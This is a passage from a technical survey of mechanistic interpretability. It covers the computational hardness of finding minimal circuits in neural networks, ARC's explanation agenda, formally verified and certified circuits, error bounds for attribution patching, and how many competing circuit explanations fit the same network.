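Adolfi and colleagues also describe a less demanding kind of circuit that is easy to find. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the network's output and includes one neuron, the breaking point, whose removal from the circuit changes that output. Some of the other neurons may contribute nothing.

Suppose a network has 1,024 neurons. The algorithm first orders them, for instance by putting those that seem least important first. It then considers removing the first neuron, the first two, the first three, and so on. The output is right by definition when no neurons are removed and wrong when all of them are, so at some point removing one more neuron must turn a right output into a wrong one.

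The algorithm finds such a place by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range:

| Test | Neurons removed | Output | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Right | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | Wrong | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | Right | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | Wrong | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | Right | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | Right | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | Right | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | Right | 700 to 704 |
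| 9 | 702 | Wrong | 700 to 702 |
| 10 | 701 | Wrong | 700 to 701 |

The output is correct with 700 neurons removed and wrong with 701. The circuit is therefore the last 324 neurons, and neuron 701 is its breaking point. Each test halves the range left to search, so a network of a million neurons would take only 20 tests, and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take 15.

The output may switch between right and wrong several times along the way, for instance if the algorithm removes a neuron that was pushing against the right answer. The method still finds one of these switches, because the lower end of the range always gives the right output and the upper end always gives the wrong one.

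The result shows that these 324 neurons are enough for this input, and that the circuit fails without neuron 701. It doesn't show whether the other 323 neurons matter, and testing neurons in a different order could give a much smaller circuit. The breaking point, neuron 701, may not matter in the full network. If neurons 300 and 701 are the two inputs to an OR gate, the algorithm removes neuron 300 before testing neuron 701. In the full network, neuron 300 is still there and can activate the gate without neuron 701.

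Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, which removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes, is well equipped to solve this easier problem. Its users would like a circuit with no unnecessary parts, or the smallest one, but ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the problems that Adolfi and colleagues proved hard. It checks that each edge matters before keeping it, but doesn't check again after later removals. For example, ACDC might keep a head that only offsets a second head pushing against the right answer, then remove the second head, which makes the first unnecessary.

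Their argument is convincing for the smallest circuit, but less complete for a circuit that merely has no smaller working circuit inside it. They prove that finding such a circuit is hard when there is also a size limit, but they list the version without a limit as open, and ACDC's users don't set a size limit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also describes intermediate goals between a single breaking point and the smallest possible circuit, and treats them as separate kinds of minimality.

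### From hard problems to missed circuits

It is tempting to conclude from these proofs that current tools must be missing circuits in real networks. That conclusion needs several steps:

1. P is not equal to NP.
2. Finding the smallest sufficient circuit is NP-hard.
3. ACDC, EAP and similar methods run in polynomial time.
4. Each of these methods therefore fails to find the smallest circuit in some networks.
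5. The networks that people study are among those on which the methods fail.
6. A method that doesn't return the smallest circuit misses something important.

The first step was still unproved in early December 2026, though few computer scientists doubt it. Even if it is false, exact search might still be impractical, because an algorithm that takes n^50 steps also counts as polynomial-time. Adolfi and colleagues proved the second step for MLPs. They argue that the result is also relevant to searches for individual neurons in transformers, which contain MLPs. The third step is true of the methods as people normally run them, and the fourth follows from the first three.

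The sixth step is doubtful because the smallest circuit leaves out duplicate routes to the right answer. A search that returns those routes may explain the network better. But this only partly avoids the difficulty, because the exact questions that would reveal a second route, such as questions about robustness, are also hard to answer.

### Whether trained networks are easier

The fifth step is the main gap. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the network in the proof was built only to encode a puzzle about a party. Training might produce networks in which the best circuit is much easier to find. For example, a network with many redundant circuits gives a search more chances to find one.

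Adolfi and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle, but say the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often return circuits that contain unnecessary parts, conflict with each other or stop being faithful on new inputs. They also defend studying the worst case, since researchers know too little about trained networks to justify a more favourable assumption. They add that if trained networks do have a helpful structure, researchers should describe it and design algorithms that use it. Checking directly whether good circuits are common would be hard, because counting a network's sufficient circuits is also intractable in general.

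These failures are weaker evidence than Adolfi and colleagues suggest, because a method can fail on an easy problem. EAP, for example, fails on a toy transformer with two heads, where a program could test every combination almost instantly. The disagreements between methods show that their shortcuts are unreliable, but not that finding the right circuit in those networks is hard.

Adolfi and colleagues also use their results to explain why a circuit can look faithful on a dataset and then fail elsewhere. Matching a network on known inputs is an easier problem than matching it on all inputs. This may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that the search tested the circuit only on the dataset, which could lead to the same failure even if both problems were easy.

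NP-complete problems are also often solvable in practice. The best-known one is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers work reasonably well on many large formulas, although they fail on the worst cases. Because the one-input versions of the sufficient-circuit, ablation and patching problems are NP-complete, a program can translate them into SAT without an exponential increase in size. One variable for each neuron could represent whether it belongs to the circuit, and the rest of the formula would encode the network's arithmetic.

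Adolfi and colleagues suggest this route but report no experiments with it. Popper shows that a similar approach can work for logical rules. But the formula for a modern language model would be enormous, and the sufficient-circuit problem can't be translated for a SAT solver when the circuit must hold on every input, unless standard conjectures are false.

### When even running the network is hard

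An older result from neuroscience shows that the problem can get much harder. Biologists sometimes switch off small groups of neurons to learn which ones a behaviour needs. In fruit flies, for example, suppressing one pair of neurons stops certain feeding behaviours. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, studied how hard it is to find such groups from a complete wiring diagram.

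Their networks are recurrent, so signals can travel in loops. They proved that even determining whether a given output neuron will ever fire is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably larger. A network of n neurons that are each on or off has 2^n possible states, and it may pass through many of them before the output fires. The result holds even when each neuron has at most six connections and the weights are limited to a few small whole numbers.

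Finding the smallest set of neurons that preserves the behaviour is therefore PSPACE-hard, and so is finding the neurons that every working circuit must contain. Transformers and MLPs don't have this problem on a single forward pass, which takes a fixed number of steps. The recurrent networks explained using MIPS don't have it either, because they stop at the end of their input list. For all these networks, a program can quickly test any one circuit on any one input, and the difficulty is choosing which circuits to test.

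### Whether an explanation can cost as little as training

Adolfi and colleagues' proofs concern a finished network, but the people who train a network can also watch it develop, which could make the search much easier. Similarly, a host who invites 20 friends to a party and then adds thousands of strangers knows who the 20 are, but a newcomer with only a list of who knows whom might never find them.

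The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems safe, hopes to find explanations by watching networks train. Its explanations are for algorithms to use and may be as long as the network's list of weights, so people may not be able to understand them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of their use, in which a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the risk by random testing would take about 10^18 tests. A program given the three conditions could estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which would take about three million tests. Adolfi and colleagues' proofs don't directly apply to such explanations, because the explanations don't have to be small.

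ARC first has to assume that suitable explanations exist. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this assumption into a conjecture about reversible logic circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output. A reversible circuit on 15-bit strings has 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If the outputs were random, about 32 of the outputs for these inputs would also end in five zeros, and the chance that none did would be roughly 10^−14.

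Some logic circuits have this unlikely property for an obvious reason. For instance, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros always gives an output that ends in ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason. More precisely, it conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checking program that takes a logic circuit and a reasonably short text. Every circuit with the property has some such text that makes the program accept it, but 99% of random circuits have none. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Allowing exceptions makes it much weaker. ARC has said that it might change its research direction if the conjecture proved false.

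Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the text. As with a sudoku puzzle, a solution can be short and easy to check but very hard to find. *Competing with sampling* therefore adds a stronger conjecture, called "train and explain", that every training method has an explaining method that runs alongside it and takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC describes an explanation that takes as long as training as a 100% "alignment tax", which it considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But the formal statement also allows a multiple of ten or a hundred, and it would be much harder to persuade a company to accept that.

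ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the method should track training. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no polynomial-time method can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless. A method that recorded each piece of structure as training added it might avoid the problem.

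Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is much more sceptical. Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 because of doubts about this plan. One worry is that an explainer might look for reasons that the network itself doesn't use. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. An explainer rewarded for finding deeper reasons might try to derive the law of gravity. According to Matolcsi, finding explanations could then take arbitrarily more resources than training, and the explainer might run out of them before it reached anything relevant to safety.

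The plan also faces a practical obstacle if a company keeps building on a model it has already trained, because nobody can watch the original training. Matolcsi thought that ARC might then have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch. He put the full plan's chance of success at about zero, and reported that people at ARC usually put it at 10 to 20%.

In a 2026 comment on Matolcsi's post, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the plan had changed. ARC no longer expects the explainer to determine which facts deserve a deeper reason. Instead, a single explanation about as large as the network should describe the structure the network has learned. The program that uses the explanation can work out unimportant details later, when a question requires them. This answers the worry about gravity fairly well, because the explainer only has to follow what the network learned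 in training. But it doesn't show that doing so would take little computation.

ARC has also acknowledged this gap. An earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, called finding explanations the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because ARC had no simple argument that it should be tractable. ARC has since developed an algorithm that estimates the average output of random MLPs more efficiently than sampling does. But random networks have little structure to explain, so this success is little evidence of how hard it is to find explanations for trained ones. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag". Matolcsi has suggested that ARC would succeed if it found one method that explains several small networks trained on different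 algorithmic tasks.

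## Circuits found with a guarantee, and the cost of the guarantee

ACDC and similar programs test a circuit on a sample of inputs, so the circuit may not match the network on untested inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan search for circuits that come with proofs. For small networks, they can prove that a circuit agrees with the network across a whole region of inputs and a whole range of replacement activations, and, under some conditions, that it has no unnecessary parts.

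### Agreement across a region of inputs

Suppose a network computes 2x + ReLU(x − 1), and a circuit leaves out the second term. Their outputs are identical at three test points, x = 0, 0.5 and 1, but differ by 0.5 at x = 1.5. If the tolerance is 0.3, the circuit passes all three tests but fails on the part of the region from 0 to 1.5 where x is above 1.3.

A verifier is a program that can check every point in the region at once. Given a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden kind of output, it tries to prove that no input in the region produces such an output. It typically calculates limits on each neuron's activation from the limits on the input, and splits the problem into smaller cases if the activation limits are too loose.

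Verifiers are built to examine one network, but this question involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, in which both halves receive the same input z. The verifier then checks that

|circuit(z) − network(z)| ≤ δ for every z in the region,

where δ is the tolerance. The shared input is essential. In the example, the network's output ranges from 0 to 3.5 and the circuit's from 0 to 3, so someone who knew only these ranges could conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 3.5. With a shared input, the 2x terms cancel and the limit falls to 0.5.

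Hadad and colleagues tested this on four small image networks. Each region contained all images that differed from a given one by at most a tiny amount at every pixel. They ran greedy removal in two ways, once checking only three given images at each step and once using the verifier to check the regions around them. They then used the verifier to count how many of the circuits found from the images alone were robust, meaning that they stayed within the tolerance across the whole region.

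| Dataset | Parts in the network | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s | 2,971 s |

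All the certified circuits were robust and only slightly larger than the sampled ones. But the low robustness figures for sampled circuits partly reflect how greedy removal works. It keeps removing parts while the difference stays within the tolerance, so it often stops close to the limit. With a tolerance of 2, a circuit that differs from the network by 1.99 on the given images and by 2.01 on an almost identical image counts as a failure. A slightly stricter tolerance during the sampled search would make the comparison fairer and take almost no extra time.

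The results also depend on the measure. When Hadad and colleagues required only that the correct digit keep half its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits were robust. Under this measure, the certified circuits had 12 neurons and the sampled ones had 5. Larger regions also require larger circuits. When the permitted change per pixel rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average certified circuit under the original measure grew from 16 neurons to 29 of the network's 34.

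### Agreement under a range of replacements

Hadad and colleagues can also require the circuit to work with a range of replacements for the activations outside it, instead of zeros or averages. The circuit runs on a fixed image x, while the full network runs on another image z and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. The verifier checks every z in a region around x.

Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this test, depending on the dataset. Certified circuits always passed and were about the same size, but each took 3 to 90 minutes to find. On CIFAR-10, the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

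The range of replacements is also narrow, because z is always almost identical to x. A part outside the circuit therefore keeps nearly its usual activation, whereas ACDC normally replaces that activation with one from a different prompt. With the narrowest range on MNIST, the certified circuits averaged 11 neurons, compared with 20 for circuits found by replacing activations with zeros. The certified circuits may be small because the rest of the network still contributes to the output.

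### Locally minimal, subset-minimal and smallest

A circuit is locally minimal if removing any single part breaks it. It is subset-minimal if removing any group of parts breaks it. It is cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer parts.

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network of six nodes and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines the nodes with XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

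| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

Two equal values cancel under XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the whole network outputs x₂. A circuit works if it also outputs x₂ for every input. These three circuits all work:

| Circuit | What happens when parts are removed | Strongest property |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Removing any one breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works | Locally minimal |
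| v₂, v₄ | Removing either or both breaks it | Subset-minimal |
| v₁ | Removing it leaves nothing | Cardinally minimal |

Greedy removal returns five nodes here when one would be enough. Starting from all six nodes, it removes v₆ and then stops, whatever order it uses, because removing any other node changes the output. Hadad and colleagues use these five nodes to illustrate quasi-minimality, but they are also locally minimal.

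The same thing can happen with ordinary neurons. In another of their examples, x lies between 0 and 1, neurons a and b both compute ReLU(x), neuron c computes x, and the output is a − b + c. When x is 1, the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. It becomes 0 without a, 2 without b, and 0 without c, so greedy removal keeps all three. But c alone gives the right output for every x in the range. A second pass wouldn't help, because the search would have to remove a and b together.

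### When greedy removal is enough

These failures can't happen if the test for a working circuit is monotonic, that is, if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. The XOR test isn't monotonic, since v₁ works but v₁ and v₂ together don't.

With a monotonic test, one pass of greedy removal always gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller working circuit, and let p be a part of the final circuit that is not in the smaller one. When the search tried removing p, every part of the smaller circuit was still present, so by monotonicity the circuit without p must have worked. The search would then have removed p, which contradicts p being in the final circuit.

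Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their test is monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes will still pass when parts are added. The circuit must agree with the network for every combination of an input and a permitted set of replacements. The region that supplies the replacements must include the whole input region, and any mixture of activations from different inputs must also occur together on some single input. The activation of any added part was then already among the permitted replacements, so the verifier has already checked everything the larger circuit can do.

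The condition about mixtures is very hard to meet. In a layered network, the first layer's activations determine the second's, so combining the first layer's activations on one image with the second layer's on another usually gives a mixture that no image produces. The MNIST network has several layers, so it probably doesn't meet the condition exactly. The guarantees of subset-minimality depend on this condition, but the proofs of agreement don't.

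### A lower limit on the smallest circuit

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, as v₂ and v₄ show. To find out how much larger, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every working circuit needs at least one. If the test is monotonic, a group is a blocking set exactly when removing it from the full network breaks the behaviour.

In the earlier example, the output needs "(A1 OR A2) AND A3". Suppose a circuit works if it contains A3 and at least one of A1 and A2. The search first removes parts one at a time and finds that only removing A3 breaks the network. The smallest circuit therefore has at least one part, but A3 alone doesn't work. The search then tries pairs and finds that removing A1 and A2 together also breaks the network. Every working circuit must therefore contain A3 and either A1 or A2, so it has at least two parts.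 A1 and A3 together work, and the two-part minimum proves that no smaller circuit does.

This reasoning fails without monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing v₂ from the full set of six nodes changes the output, but v₁ works without v₂.

Hadad and colleagues tried this on the MNIST network with groups of up to three neurons, of which there are 6,579, and allowed the verifier up to 30 seconds per query. In some of the 50 runs, greedy removal reached the lower limit exactly, so the circuit it found was a smallest one if the test was monotonic. Where a gap remained, either greedy removal had missed a smaller circuit or larger blocking sets would have raised the limit.

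One excluded run returned a circuit with no neurons. The replacement activations came from images so similar to the original that those activations alone produced the right output.

### What stands between this and language models

The networks in these experiments have between 8 and 72 parts, while GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. On CIFAR-10, the search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, a pass over GPT-2 small's edges would take about 16 days, so the number of parts alone would be manageable.

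The main problem is that each check would be far harder. Exact verification is NP-hard even for ReLU networks. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle moderately large image networks, but transformers remain a major challenge. Attention multiplies activations together, so the bounds a verifier computes tend to loosen with each layer.

The region of inputs to check is also less clear for text. Slightly changing every pixel gives another valid image, but slightly changing the numbers that represent a word usually doesn't give another word. For the "Mary" task, a more useful region would be every choice of names in a fixed sentence. With 100 names for the two people, there are only 9,900 combinations, so a program could test them all without a verifier. This would prove that the circuit agrees with the network on that sentence, but not on others.

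### A guarantee that a circuit is stable

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different guarantee that is practical for GPT-2 small. They ask whether a circuit would change if the examples had been slightly different. Their method runs an existing search, such as EAP-IG, on many random subsets of the data and counts how often the search includes each part. If more than a share τ of the runs agree on whether to include a part, the method certifies it as in or out. Otherwise, it makes no decision and leaves the part out.

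Suppose each run drops every example with probability 0.9, and τ is also 0.9. If someone changes any four examples, the chance that a run drops all four, and so is unaffected, is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Even if the other 34% of runs all switched from including a part to excluding it, at least 56% would still include it, which is still a majority. The full guarantee is statistical because the method estimates these shares from a limited number of runs.

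On language tasks, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary EAP-IG circuits and were at least as accurate. But stability doesn't show that a circuit is faithful or that the search missed nothing. Plain EAP gives both inputs of an OR gate a score of zero on every subset, so the certification method would certify that both are outside the circuit. If a search picks one input on half the subsets and the other on the rest, the method makes no decision on either, and both are left out of the circuit.

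### Putting a limit on what a search missed

Researchers can estimate how much a fast search has missed instead of proving that a circuit is right. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studies attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of individual components, much as EAP does for edges. Testing each component exactly can be impractical. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, a 1,024-token prompt involves about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and testing them all would take ten months even at 100 tests a second.

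Researchers therefore usually test only the components with the highest estimates. This exposes any that the estimate overrated, but not those it underrated. Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for underrating:

- An attention weight may be so close to its maximum that a small change has no effect, although the full change would. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights instead of estimating them from the slope.
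- A component's direct effect on the output may nearly cancel its effect through later layers, so a small error in either can hide the total. AtP* ignores the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates.

AtP* can still miss components, so the AtP* paper adds a check. The check repeatedly corrupts a random selection of the components that AtP* ranked low and measures the change in the output. For each component, it then compares the average change in runs that corrupted that component with the average in runs that didn't. If effects add up, the other components' effects average out, and the difference estimates that component's own effect.

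For example, suppose there are 400 runs, and half of them corrupt a certain neuron. The average effect is 0.31 in those runs and 0.30 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The difference is 0.01, and its standard error is √(0.2²/200 + 0.2²/200) = 0.02. With 99% confidence, the neuron's effect is therefore below about

0.01 + 2.33 × 0.02 = 0.057.

With 1,600 runs, the standard error halves and the limit falls to about 0.033. The same runs give a limit for each of the other components, and the highest of these limits bounds the largest effect that AtP* missed. The number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of components, though more components make each run noisier.

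The effect of corrupting components together isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact only in pairs, corrupting random groups gives each component an estimate equal to its own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with the others, where p is the chance of corrupting each one. They treat this extra term as a bias, but it helps find backups. If an OR gate has inputs A1 and A2, corrupting either alone has no effect, and corrupting both has an effect of 1. With p = 0.5, half the runs that corrupt one input also corrupt the other, so both get an estimate of 0.5. Corrupting random groups can therefore reveal OR gates that tests of single components miss.

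This stops working when there are many backups. If any one of twenty heads is enough, corrupting a head matters only when the run also corrupts the other nineteen. With p = 0.5, that happens about once in 524,000 runs. The limit could then be very low even though the twenty heads together are essential.

### Newer corrections to the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, try to predict which attribution patching estimates are wrong. Attribution patching treats the output as changing along a straight line, so they add a correction for curvature. If the slope gives an estimate of 0.1 and the curvature is 0.6, the corrected estimate is 0.1 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.4. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, which here is 0.3 / 0.1 = 3. A high score marks an estimate as untrustworthy.

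A head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names ranks 7th by its true effect on the "Mary" task but only 27th by attribution patching. The reliability score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, flagging scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 40% of all components were flagged, and most of those flags were false alarms.

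Zhang and Wang also derive a limit on the error that remains after the correction, based on a three-point estimate of how quickly the curvature changes. The limit held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is a useful guide but not a guarantee. They tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters and note that it doesn't address circuit completeness or minimality. Like exact tests of single components, the correction can't reveal an OR gate.

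Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use a small sample to correct the estimates for untested components. They measure perhaps 32 or 64 components exactly, chosen from across the range of estimates, and add the median error to every untested estimate. They use their remaining measurements on the components with the highest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error on Gemma-2-9B was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to measure only the components with the highest estimates. The method also reduced the error on a 32-billion-parameter model, where they measured about 1% of the neurons in each layer.

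The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the highest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings. Testing only the top candidates therefore gives little information about the rest, although people often check these methods this way.

A more accurate average doesn't necessarily mean fewer important components are missed. On Gemma-2-9B, both approaches already found nearly all of the ten components with the largest effects. Adding the same amount to the estimate for every untested component also leaves their order unchanged, except where the sign of an estimate matters. Zhang and colleagues don't give a limit on the largest effect still missed, but someone could get one by using their method first and then testing random groups of the remaining components.

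## When several explanations fit equally well

Two searches of the same network often return different explanations. If one explanation scores higher, the other search missed it, and a better search would help. If both score the same, both searches may have worked perfectly, and a better search might only find more explanations with that score. Disagreement alone doesn't show which case applies, so it makes sense to start by scoring both explanations on the same data with the same kind of ablation. Even if their scores are equal, a third explanation might score higher than both. In a very small network, researchers can check for one by testing every candidate.

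### Identifiability

Statisticians call a model identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. Suppose y = a · b · x. Measurements of x and y might show that a · b is 6, but no amount of data can distinguish a = 2 and b = 3 from a = 3 and b = 2. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers use to judge them.

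A test of every circuit in a small network trained to compute XOR found 85 that each gave the right answer for every input with the rest of the network deleted. The network had two inputs, two layers of three neurons each and one output.

They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. One neuron can allow several readings. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2 as "on". The readings of different neurons have to fit together, but each circuit still had an average of 535.8 combinations that did, or about 45,500 across all circuits.

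Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm. They took two formulas for XOR and used patching to look for neurons that could carry out each step. Both formulas passed every test, with 159 perfect matches between formulas and neurons.

Larger networks had many more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow them down to one.

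The problem is probably less severe for real tasks than these numbers suggest. XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though it levelled off after four gates. But they also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Each of these, combined with the intact earlier layers, is a working circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least that many.

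### Alternative circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives to one they have found. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to find a circuit in GPT-2 small, then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. On the "Mary" task, the two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would. Each circuit always ranks "Mary" above "John", even with everything outside it set to zero.

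They conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms for this task, all active in normal operation, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would achieve, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. An independent second circuit should have kept working, unless it needed the 96 edges it shares with the first or the rest of the network interfered with it.

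The edges that circuits share seem to matter. Twenty circuits found with the overlap penalty had only 11 edges in common, but a circuit of just 11 shared edges reached over 90% accuracy. Three of those edges, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output, reached 87%.

That head is one of several that Wang and colleagues found to push the output away from "Mary". It suppresses names that it attends to, and "John" occurs twice in the prompt. The three-edge circuit may therefore favour "Mary" simply because it suppresses "John" more. If so, it does the task well by a method that the whole network mostly doesn't use. Chen, Jin and colleagues also found good circuits without these three edges when they searched separately for each of the two possible orders of the names.

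Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested three language models on questions with an intermediate step, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, a very small part of the model, and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer is the intermediate step. In 28 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, for instance "Simba" over "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

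This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less sure of its answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so this is only suggestive. The pattern is plausible, because a small push is enough to change a close decision. The number of explanations that fit depends partly on how demanding the test is.

### What disagreement between runs shows

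Repeated runs of one method can also disagree. Anani and colleagues note that swapping examples for equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially, and an OR gate can make a search's choice between two edges arbitrary.

Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their copying experiment to find out what such differences mean. They kept the task the same but drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of the five Pythia models.

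They measured the overlap between two circuits' edges by IoU. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.37. Someone might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. But circuits from the same band had an overlap of only 0.39, so word frequency explains very little of the disagreement. Three further tests also suggest that the mechanism is the same:

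- Edges that ACDC found for only one band also help with the others. In the largest model, adding them to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own band and by 0.73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81 to 97% of the gain on their own.
- In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions achieved nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.
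- In the same four models, the researchers copied activations at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

The third test is weaker than it looks because it worked best in late layers, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then the model may already have found the answer, so the test may show only that the model stores answers the same way for rare and common words.

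The title *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also goes further than the paper's evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues accept that the models may contain several independent routes for copying. Their results support only the narrower claim that the models don't seem to use different routes for rare and common words.

They also checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, with the first token of the prompt determining whether to copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of these networks, ablating attention heads broke copying but not recall, and ablating MLPs did the opposite. Circuits for the two rules had an overlap of only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other.

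Mahale (2026) argues in *Explanation Multiplicity* that circuits can differ in function as well as structure. Mahale ran searches for the "Mary" task in GPT-2 small with many combinations of method, ablation, score and other settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of these combinations produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. The circuits also tended to get different examples right, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect.

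Mahale concludes that these circuits are not one mechanism in different forms. But a third of them have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits got about half the examples right, roughly what guessing would achieve. Circuits that can't do the task are weak evidence of how the network does it. The low agreement among larger circuits is better evidence, since circuits of some sizes reached 95% accuracy and kappa still stayed below 0.05. But that low agreement shows only that their few mistakes fell on different examples, which differences in ablation could cause.

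### One circuit that hides two mechanisms

Agreement between runs can be misleading too, because a single circuit may combine several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this by mixing examples from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does as well as the whole model, and one with a faithfulness of 0 does no better than an empty circuit.

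| Examples used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Its score does not show that it contains two mechanisms. About 98% of its edges also appear in at least one of the single-task circuits.

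The same thing could happen within what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, such as "Mary" sentences with three people instead of two, and found a circuit for each variant. They tested 136 pairs of circuits on each other's examples. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

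They argue that looking for one circuit per task hides such differences. This can happen, but it's hard to say how often. The 86 one-way pairs are ambiguous, because one variant may use the same mechanism as the other plus a few extra parts. Only the 7 pairs that failed in both directions, about 5% of the total, are strong evidence of different mechanisms.

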